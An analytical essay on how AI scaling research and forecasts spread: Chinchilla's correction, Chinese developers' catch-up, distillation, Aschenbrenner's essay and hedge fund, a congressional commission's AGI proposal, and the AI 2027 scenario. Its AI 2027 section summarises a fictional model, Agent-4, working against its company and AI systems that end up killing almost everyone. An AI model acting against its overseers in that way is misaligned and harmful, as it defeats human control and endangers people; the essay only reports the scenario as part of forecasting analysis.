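Buck Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla law before DeepMind published it. If he is right, two of the leading laboratories learned very little from the paper. He gives no names, dates or documents, and there seems to be no second public source. His claim is plausible, however, because several researchers who wrote the 2020 law left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and they were better placed than almost anybody to discover their own mistake.

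The models built in this period help to date when each laboratory learned of the correction. OpenAI sized GPT-3 according to the old law in 2020, so if its staff found the correction before DeepMind published it, they probably did so between then and March 2022. DeepMind evidently did not know it when it designed Gopher. Microsoft helped to build Megatron-Turing NLG while it was a major investor in OpenAI, so either OpenAI had not yet found the correction or it did not pass it on to that model's designers. About a week after DeepMind's paper, Google's separate research division published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and fewer than two training tokens per parameter. The result had apparently not reached that team in time, although both groups had the same parent company.

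The category "frontier laboratories" is therefore too broad here. The paper may have added almost nothing to what OpenAI and Anthropic knew about training, while correcting an expensive mistake at Google and Microsoft. But even OpenAI and Anthropic could have learned that DeepMind knew the correction and that every follower soon would, which mattered to a company that had expected to keep an advantage.

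DeepMind's paper surprised people outside the laboratories. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post written a week later, calls it a "bombshell". Its author had predicted a year earlier that developers would soon build much larger models, but had since watched them repeatedly replicate GPT-3 without going far beyond its size. The paper offered the explanation that adding parameters had been a poor way to use compute. Shlegeris says that earlier access to the law would have helped him predict AI progress. Forecasts based on parameter counts alone would have missed the improvement that developers could get from the same compute.

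### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training compute and details of how the company had built its dataset. Anthropic has also kept the sizes of its Claude models private. Without a model's size and number of training tokens, an outsider cannot use the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D and has to estimate compute from chips, electricity or prices. The pretraining results that OpenAI released in November 2026 show how its loss has fallen over time, but a follower cannot use such a curve to decide how to divide a budget without the sizes and token counts behind it.

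OpenAI gave more detail about gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for download in August 2025. It stated their sizes and the hours of chip time used to train the larger one, but described the training data only as trillions of tokens. Readers can therefore estimate the compute but not the number of tokens per parameter.

Other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have disclosed more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of training tokens to parameters that range from about 1.7 for GPT-3 to about 1,875 for Meta's LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters. The LLaMA-3 figure implies about 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute for a model less than a twentieth of its size. Such reports show how far developers have moved above the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, as LLaMA did in 2023. Some followers, such as the Chinese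 developer DeepSeek, have also measured the scaling laws themselves.

Shlegeris thinks that open-weight models reveal much of what matters about training, including reinforcement learning, and that the secrets their developers still keep, such as the mix of training data, are not very important for AI safety. But the mix may matter more to a follower than the token count, as Meta's trouble with MMLU suggests. A follower that copied an open-weight model's published size and token count could also expect a worse model if the original was trained partly on a stronger model's outputs and the follower did not have them.

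## Chinese developers and Western scaling research

More than two years before OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu showed that a model's error falls predictably as its training data grows. Since 2020, ideas about scaling have mostly passed from the West to China, and several Chinese founders have described what they took from Western research. It is much harder to tell how far that research helped them catch up.

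### Baidu's earlier result

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained strong existing models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step. They searched for the best model size for each subset. The experiments used the equivalent of about 50 years of computing time on a single chip. In all four fields, error followed a power law in the amount of data (D). For language models that predict whole words, the loss fell as D^−0.066, so doubling the data cut it by about 4%, and cutting it by 10% took about five times as much data. They suggested using such curves to project how much compute a developer would need to reach a given accuracy.

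Baidu's researchers also measured how the best model size grew with the amount of data, D. For language models it grew as D^0.69 to D^0.92, so data should grow faster than model size. If training reads each token once, compute, C, is proportional to model size times data, and these results imply that the best model size grows as about C^0.41 to C^0.48. OpenAI's 2020 law gave C^0.73, and DeepMind's 2022 correction gave C^0.46 to C^0.50, so Baidu's figures were much closer to DeepMind's. The conversion is rough, because Baidu used an older type of network and looked for the best model for each dataset, not for each compute budget. Still, Kaplan and colleagues mentioned this 2017 study as disagreeing with their results, and it was publicly available.

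Hestness and colleagues worked at Baidu's laboratory in California, and some of what the laboratory knew probably reached American companies through its staff. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, had worked there on a speech-recognition system whose error also fell as a power law in the amount of training data, and he later co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper. Mostofa Patwary co-wrote Baidu's paper, which had the better result, and then, at NVIDIA, the paper on Megatron-Turing NLG, which was still trained on too little text for its size, about half a token per parameter.

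Western researchers credited Baidu's study, which *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) calls the most relevant earlier work on data scaling. But Baidu does not seem to have gained much from being early. When Huawei announced a language model with about 200 billion parameters in April 2021, the model's makers believed no Chinese developer had published a larger one.

### Huawei's PanGu-α

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Huawei model that appeared 11 months after GPT-3. The researchers say that GPT-3 and their own preliminary experiments inspired their choice of architecture. They also followed GPT-3's method of training a classifier to filter out poor documents. Both choices affected how Huawei built the model, so they are good evidence that the GPT-3 paper shaped its decisions.

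Zeng and colleagues could not get Chinese text or software for Huawei's chips from the GPT-3 paper. The largest Chinese text collections they knew of held about 300 gigabytes, so they gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data and filtered it down to 1.1 terabytes. They trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors and had to develop a way to split the model and its data across them.

Like GPT-3, Huawei's largest model was too big for its training data. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 1.1 terabytes is about 370 billion characters, and fewer tokens, because a token often covers more than one character. Under DeepMind's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model of at most 18 billion parameters. Huawei's largest version had 207 billion, while its middle version, with 13 billion, was about the right size. The GPT-3 paper probably saved Huawei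 a lot of time in choosing a design, but it also encouraged Huawei to build a model more than ten times too large for its data.

### What the founders say they used

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he runs. That May, he told Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that large language models all rested on published papers and code. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own models by the following year. He said DeepSeek could replicate existing models cheaply in a few training attempts, but original research would cost more because it required many experiments and comparisons.

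Liang also came close to saying that GPT-3 changed a decision at High-Flyer. The fund built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021 for 1 billion yuan, and he said GPT-3 had made it clear that AI would need a great deal of compute. But the fund had already grown from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and he attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity. He was also speaking after ChatGPT's success, so hindsight may have affected his recollection. GPT-3 may have led High-Flyer to buy more chips or buy them sooner, but his account alone is not enough to establish that.

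In a second interview, from July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang compared the scaling law to Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. He said Chinese companies had treated both as something that fell from the sky, when generations of Western-led technical communities had worked to create them. His interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Liang thought Llama was about two generations behind the best designs in how efficiently it could be trained and run. If he was right, companies that copied it were using more compute than they needed.

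DeepSeek used published work differently in its V2 model, as a starting point for its own design. One of its young researchers reviewed how attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, had developed, and then designed an alternative. A team spent months experimenting to get it to work. The new design used 5–13% as much memory as the usual one. DeepSeek then published the design, and a former OpenAI employee applied V2's training setup to his own models.

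Yang Zhilin, who co-founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took a more general lesson from scaling research. In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he said that after 70 or 80 years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law". Later that year, as KrASIA reported, he said the law still held but that what developers were scaling had changed. These remarks show that he believed in scaling, but he could have learned about it in ways other than reading. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. According to *Yang Zhilin*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he worked with Huawei on an early version of PanGu in 2020 and travelled to the United States in December 2022 to learn more about ChatGPT and recruit staff.

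### Information, chips or talent

In 2024 Liang thought that lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. This fourfold handicap came on top of the American restrictions on chip exports. DeepSeek has measured scaling laws itself, but its own experiments could not show how far behind it was, so Liang needed evidence about foreign models, presumably from papers and released models.

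He also blamed a lack of confidence, saying that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too big and chose to work on applications. If so, public evidence of America's lead discouraged some followers from competing, which fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that such evidence reduces competition between rivals who are far apart.

By 2026 Liang blamed nearly all of China's AI gap with the US on compute. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports the minutes of an investor meeting at which Liang said that differences in talent, models and applications all came from computing resources. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang said it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading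 American companies' compute.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which contains a Chinese transcript dated 20 May, warns that software transcribed the recording, AI edited the transcript, and names and numbers may be wrong. Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to stress compute because investors can fund chips more easily than ideas.

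The minutes do give a persuasive example of a limit that information cannot remove. Liang said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (those used for any single token), while the most advanced Chinese models had tens of billions. A model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute if its training data grows in proportion. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train an 800-billion model even if it spent all its new funding on compute. A paper explaining exactly how to train one would have been of little immediate use to DeepSeek.

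Yang's plans seem to have met the same limit. In the 2024 interview he was confident of training a model with 10^26 FLOP, about 300 times GPT-3's compute, within a year. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of that. If Liang's description is right, Chinese models were probably still well short of Yang's target two years later, at least in pretraining.

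In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe hearing similar complaints at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Practitioners repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones. Frontier developers therefore still trained largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware through partners outside China. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took up engineers' time, so the shortage of good chips was partly a shortage of engineers too.

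Liang also links talent to chips. In Huxiu's summary, he attributes the talent gap to Chinese researchers being able to run fewer experiments. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad, and he described its members as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. In The Low Down's (2026) partial translation of the transcript, he says that shortages of trained people usually pass in two or three years.

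He explained a gap in data differently. He considered expert annotation, in which skilled people write or check training examples, the main gap in the later stages of training. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese companies had been doing it seriously for only about half a year, and about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. In one answer he said DeepSeek could not afford as much annotation as the Americans, and in another that the constraint was time, not money or chips. Either way, published scaling research does not help much, because it does not include the annotated examples.

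A shortage of chips also limits what a developer can learn, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and learn things their rivals do not know. Publications should therefore be especially valuable to Chinese developers, since they replace experiments those developers lack the compute to run. But leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models than they did in 2020, and followers' own experiments become more important as leaders disclose less.

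### How far behind

Estimates of the Chinese lag range from six to 18 months. According to Zhang, the minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind. Transformer estimated about seven months. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. That would be at most about nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so Tang presumably relied on published test results to judge what his company had to match.

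These estimates partly measure different things. Zhang's figure is for DeepSeek alone, which may not be the leading Chinese developer, while Li's is for China's AI industry. Transformer and Tang were describing China's best models, and Tang was also promoting his industry. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only four points below Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's index in July, but a gap in scores does not convert directly into months.

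Outsiders usually measure the lag between release dates, which makes it look shorter. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1. But an early version of o1 existed inside OpenAI by November 2023, so DeepSeek was about 14 months behind the earliest known version. That is within the 12 to 18 months given in the minutes.

### What publication contributed

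Chinese developers could sometimes catch up quickly on methods that Western companies kept secret. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 by four months, although OpenAI had not published o1's method, while Huawei took 11 months to follow GPT-3, whose method was public. This difference does not show that publication was useless, because Huawei had to assemble a huge Chinese text collection, while DeepSeek already had experienced staff and a working base model, and o1's release had shown that the approach worked.

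Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model, but not knowledge of its developer's methods. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillation can be legitimate, but is a problem when competitors use it to acquire other laboratories' capabilities "in a fraction of the time". If distillation explains much of the recent progress, stricter limits on publishing would do little to slow Chinese developers. Western companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its main products on Moonshot's K2.5.

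As a rough estimate, if the leading companies' compute grows fivefold each year, a company with a twentieth of their compute today has what they had about 22 months ago, and without any newer knowledge it should be about 22 months behind. DeepSeek put its lag at 12 to 18 months, which leaves a difference of four to 10 months to be explained by published research, distillation and its own inventions. The share due to publications must be smaller, unless other problems, such as its shortage of annotated data, would otherwise have left DeepSeek more than 22 months behind.

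The result depends heavily on how much compute DeepSeek has. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that it already had more than 50,000 chips of that generation. If it has 50,000 and the leaders have the 400,000 implied by the minutes, compute alone would put it about 15 or 16 months behind, which may fully explain its lag. ChinaTalk says that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total AI compute, because satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains or how heavily its owner uses them.

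Published research probably did most to shorten Chinese developers' lag behind Western ones between 2020 and 2022, when Western developers disclosed the sizes, data and training methods of their largest models and Chinese developers had little experience of their own. Since then it has probably shortened the lag by only months, but the evidence for both judgements is thin.

Better evidence would include dated plans showing that a developer changed the size of a training run when DeepMind's correction came out. Investigators could also compare how long Chinese developers took to reproduce many published and unpublished methods, allowing for the compute each method needed. A technical report showing that a Chinese developer used Epoch AI's compute estimates to choose the size of a training run would also help, but one that only compared the developer's model with American models on METR's chart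 would not.

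## Two timeline essays in American finance and government

American investors and officials have money and legal powers that Chinese developers lack, but few of them have trained a model. Two essays by former OpenAI employees reached many of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with four colleagues in April 2025. Both writers thought AI could begin doing its own research by about 2027. People who think the essays were influential often cite Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, a recommendation to Congress and a remark by the vice president.

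### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner estimates in *Situational Awareness* that the compute behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. He estimates a similar yearly gain from better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute. Multiplied together, these gains increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year by his figures, or 10,000-fold in four years.

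He then matches effective compute to human abilities. In his view GPT-2, released in 2019, was about as capable as a preschool child, and GPT-4, released in 2023, was like a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size by the end of 2027, which would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, "strikingly plausible" by then. He estimates that the best model of 2027 might have 1,000 to a million times GPT-4's effective compute, with a best guess of about 100,000 times.

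Aschenbrenner also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", or letting a model use abilities it already has but cannot show. For example, a chatbot that must answer at once could do more if it had tools and time to think. He gives no yearly rate for these gains, so they are harder to check than the other gains he forecasts.

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the one from compute to school ages. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, 10,000 times as much compute cuts a model's loss by about 37%, but the law does not predict which jobs the better model could do. His evidence for this step is the impression that a few successive models made on their users, and critics have therefore called his units vague and his charts misleading. He could correctly reply that people who distrusted the same trend after GPT-2 and GPT-3 were wrong both times, but two successes are weak evidence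 that the trend will hold a third time.

He thinks AGI will come either this decade or much later, because spending cannot keep growing at its present rate. A company can raise the cost of a training run from $100 million to $10 billion, but after a few more such increases it would need a large share of the economy. Only readers who believe that the next few orders of magnitude are enough for AGI will take this as a reason to expect it soon, and others may conclude that progress will slow before AGI arrives.

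Aschenbrenner then argues that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do a decade's worth of algorithmic research in a year or less. He doubts that start-ups can control the result or keep it from Chinese spies, and expects the American government to take charge. The chapter summaries, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) reprinted for a public talk with him that September, put "some form of government AGI project" in 2027 or 2028. He imagines the leading researchers moving to a secure site and the companies working much as defence contractors do. Because he both predicts and recommends this project, if a government started one, it would be unclear whether its officials had taken his advice or reached the same conclusion on their own, as he had predicted.

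### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner invested on the basis of his own forecast. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. When he announced the essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." This was a claim about markets as well as technology, and he stood to profit if it was true. He had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*

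The fund's quarterly filings showed about $250 million in American shares and options at the end of 2024 and about $5.5 billion a year later. These totals are a poor measure of the fund's size, because a filing counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers and leaves out private companies, bets against shares and most foreign holdings. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The largest positions in the filings included Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centres, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The fund also bought shares in bitcoin miners, whose power connections AI companies wanted.

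Returns in 2026 were far higher. The Straits Times reports a gain of 270% after fees from January to May. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, which draws on the Financial Times and CNBC, reports 439% for the first half of the year and a peak of $45 billion in assets. (The higher figure in the headline of AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) is apparently in Singapore dollars.) If the two returns are comparable, the fund gained about 46% in June alone. A gain of 439% would turn $8.3 billion into $45 billion without any new money, so most of the fund's size at its peak probably came from rising prices, not from investors persuaded by an essay.

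The fund collapsed in late July. It had borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies that build AI infrastructure and had bet against software companies such as Adobe. The AI shares fell, the software bet also lost money, and the fund's banks demanded more cash. On 30 July it sold nearly all its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Some of those shares soon recovered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a week later that the fund had returned with a $400 million bet.

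Borrowing can ruin an investor whose forecast is right. For example, a fund with $1 billion of its own borrows $2 billion and buys $3 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, it loses $600 million, or 60% of its own money. It then owes five times what it has left, and its lenders can force it to sell before the shares recover. Aschenbrenner's essay forecast AI progress several years ahead, which is little help to a fund that could be forced to sell next week. The Decoder notes that the construction of data centres and power plants he predicted is under way, and that investors sold because they doubted it would be profitable. The earlier gains and the collapse are therefore both weak evidence about whether the essay's forecast of AI progress is right.

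It is harder to tell what the fund's investors learned from the essay. Aschenbrenner's biographical note, published with the essay, named the anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They had committed money before the essay was public. They may have seen a draft, but they were also well connected in Silicon Valley and had probably heard much of the argument in person.

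Later investors could read the essay for free and buy shares in chip and power companies without paying a fee. Those who invested in his fund were presumably paying for something else, such as his judgement, his contacts or a share in private companies. The fund holds a stake in Anthropic, which was not publicly traded when he acquired it. For these investors, the essay may have been most useful as evidence that he understood the subject. Even readers who could not judge the argument could see that it was long and detailed, and that he had recently worked at OpenAI.

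If some of the fund's investors would never have found it without the essay, the essay changed a decision, which is the strongest grade of uptake. But it could have done so without changing their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Asking each investor what they expected before June 2024, and what they bought besides a share of the fund, would help show whether their beliefs changed too. People who read the essay and bought chip shares themselves have left no trace.

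Many other investors studied the fund's filings for clues about the next big AI trade, according to The Straits Times. They were learning from his positions, but with a reporting delay of up to 45 days. The list of holdings for the end of June was not due until 14 August, two weeks after the fund had sold almost everything on it. Interest in Aschenbrenner continued after the collapse. In November 2026, Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio* presented his top ten picks, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and return to trading with borrowed money.

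### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress and has no power to spend money or make rules. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the American effort to build the atomic bomb. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, describes the programme as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

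It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is stricter, since a system that only matched human abilities would fit the first.

The Commission asked Congress to take two specific steps. The first was to give the executive branch authority to sign large multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The second was to direct the secretary of defence to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. The Commission did not propose a budget.

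The programme is the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The recommendations follow the order of the chapters, so their numbering is a poor guide to importance, but the Commission marked ten as particularly significant, apparently including this one. News reports made the proposal sound more official than it was. The headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes the recommendation to Congress, although the article correctly attributes it to a commission. Some readers abroad may have seen only the headline.

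The chapter's main discussion of AI and its notes mention neither Aschenbrenner nor his essay, so the uptake ranks below a mention on the scale used here. The essay may still have influenced the chapter, since an official body might have reason not to cite a 165-page essay by a 22-year-old fund manager.

Several facts suggest that the essay influenced the report. It appeared five months earlier and, according to The Straits Times, gained attention among policymakers in Washington. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September, shortly before her father won the presidency. Like Aschenbrenner, the Commission wanted the government to work through contracts with companies and compared the effort to the atomic bomb. The recommendation also has little connection with the rest of its chapter, which covers chips, cloud computing, data and Chinese language models, reports that the United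 States leads in most of them, and does not mention AGI. The idea therefore probably came from outside the Commission's published research, and the essay is an obvious candidate.

There are good reasons to think the idea came from elsewhere. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed it. He said he had urged his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. He compared the programme with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, which had both relied on contracts with industry. He does not mention the essay in the published excerpt of the interview, but nobody asked him about it.

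The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was also studying AI before the essay existed. Its hearing record, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), on which the chapter draws, dates from 1 February 2024. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who gave the opening statement, was an adviser to Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. Karp had compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb in the New York Times in July 2023. When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the chapter gives no evidence for this claim. He could have taken the atomic bomb comparison from Karp without reading Aschenbrenner.

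The Commission's omissions are also evidence against the essay's influence. Aschenbrenner wanted a state project largely because he thought companies could not protect their secrets or control superintelligent systems. The Commission addressed neither problem in its recommendation and asked only for speed, money and priority. It also defined AGI differently. Anyone who had worked closely from the essay would probably have kept some of his reasoning or his definition.

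The essay may have made the idea easier to propose, but the evidence that it caused the recommendation is weak. The Commission's drafts and working papers may provide better evidence. The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to the Commission and generally makes such documents public. If a draft from before June 2024 contains the AGI programme, the published essay cannot have been its source. If the programme first appears in a draft from that summer, the case that it came from the essay becomes much stronger, especially if Kuiken or his staff had circulated the essay.

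The recommendation has had little effect. In February 2025 Axios reported that commissioners were still presenting the report to Congress and the new administration, while Congress was mostly occupied with the budget. DeepSeek's recent success had given them a new argument. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a different proposal, to create a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

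The executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 did use the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The programme uses the Department of Energy's laboratories, computers and data to speed up scientific research with AI, whereas the Commission had proposed a race to AGI. By then the comparison was so common that it could have come from many sources.

### *AI 2027* and its official readers

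Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put his shares at risk, and some readers trusted him more for it. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the following five years that proved unusually accurate. His co-authors on the scenario were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI policy advocate Thomas Larsen, the student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote it in a livelier style.

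*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Each new model speeds up the company's research, so the next model arrives sooner.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's situation | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps staff write code | 1.5 times |
| Late 2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
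| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than the best human researchers | about 50 times |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the AI model Agent-2 from a leading American company in February 2027. In October, somebody leaks evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. If the committee continues the race with China, the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. If it slows down, the company builds safer systems, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

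The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A technical supplement extrapolates the time horizon and gives this version a lot of weight. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third about 3.2, and an infinite number of doublings fits into 40 months. The curve would therefore reach tasks of any length within 40 months, even ones that take people a thousand years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues justified the assumption by arguing that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. This is plausible, but METR's data in early 2025 covered tasks of an hour or so, which are too short to test it.

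The group developed the scenario partly through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the president, the head of an AI company or the Chinese government and decide what to do as AI improves. More than 100 people gave feedback. Players have included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Of everything connected with the two essays, these exercises probably gave officials the best opportunity to learn, because players have to choose under pressure and see how others react. But the public cannot attend them. Like Aschenbrenner's investors, the players learned more from private access than from the free text.

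The best-known official reader is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo on his podcast about superintelligence and the end of human work. A few days later, on the day after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome. According to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but had not listened to the episode, and that the subject worried him. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He hoped the Church would offer the moral leadership on AI that he thought governments could not.

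This is good evidence that Vance read at least some of *AI 2027*, since he raised it himself and knew who had written it. It still counts only as a mention, because the dilemma he described, though central to the scenario, was already a common argument in Washington. Three months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. If the scenario changed his mind about anything, it has not shown in policy.

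Evidence from Congress is even weaker. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, members of both parties asked witnesses about AGI and loss of control. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and propose ways of managing artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. *AI 2027* covers all of these subjects, but they also appear in many other places, including *Situational Awareness*, and bills do not cite their sources. Similarity of subject matter is therefore not a trace of any grade, and neither the hearing nor the bill should count as uptake without further evidence.

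One way to look for more evidence of the scenario's influence is to search for terms it coined. An official who wrote about a "superhuman coder" or a fixed "progress multiplier" would reveal the source. Terms such as "superintelligence" and "loss of control" don't help because they are much older than either essay.

### What was new in them

Aschenbrenner was open about where his views came from. He wrote about the people building AI in San Francisco and promised readers, "Let me tell you what we see." Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called his essay a "useful, eye-opening synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations". Anyone who had taken part in those conversations would have found few new facts in it. The compute figures came largely from Epoch AI and were already public.

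One passage did give outsiders information that laboratory staff already had. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner listed letting a model think for much longer before it answers among the gains from unhobbling, and estimated that this could improve performance as much as several orders of magnitude of extra compute. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which worked this way, and an early version had existed inside the company while he worked there. He did not describe OpenAI's method, and researchers elsewhere were discussing the same idea. Still, an investor who took the passage seriously when it appeared was about three months ahead of the public evidence, which is close to Buck Shlegeris's guess of how much of a lead inside information gives.

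*AI 2027* appeared after reasoning models had become public and contains less information of this kind. Laboratory staff had supplied part of its content through their feedback, so information passed in both directions. They may have learned more from the scenario about matters outside their own work, such as how quickly a government might step in or what a rival might do after a theft. But nobody has observed such events, so a researcher who plays the president in an exercise gets only the other players' guesses, and they may all have read the same forecasts. Readers in Congress had more to learn, because few of them knew that the companies were planning to automate their own research.

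It is too early to judge the forecasts, since 2027 has not begun. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely single year. His own median was 2028 when they published, and by late 2025 he had moved it to about 2030, which is the delay that Gary Marcus seized on. Events in 2026 have matched the scenario better. METR's study of Anthropic in November estimated that the speed-up from AI was about a factor of two, and *AI 2027* gives the same factor for late 2026. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, and the speed-up would have to reach four by March 2027 and about 50 by September to keep pace with the scenario.

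Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well on investment in chips and power, but less well so far on the role of government. He expected the American government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and the closest it has come is a commission's recommendation that Congress does not appear to have acted on.

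## The METR time-horizon chart

The dates in *AI 2027* depend heavily on a chart that METR first published in March 2025 and has extended as stronger models have come out. Investors and laboratories follow the chart, and METR's staff have explained in unusual detail how people misread it. Their explanations make it easier than with most forecasts to compare readers' conclusions with what the evidence supported.

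### From human times to a trend line

METR begins by collecting tasks. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they come from three collections, SWAA (short computer actions), HCAST (a broader set of software problems) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). One easy task is to identify which of several files contains the passwords, when one has "passwords" in its name. Computing basic statistics from a data file takes a data scientist five to 15 minutes. One hard task is to train a language model without using division or exponentiation, which prevents an AI from copying a standard tutorial.

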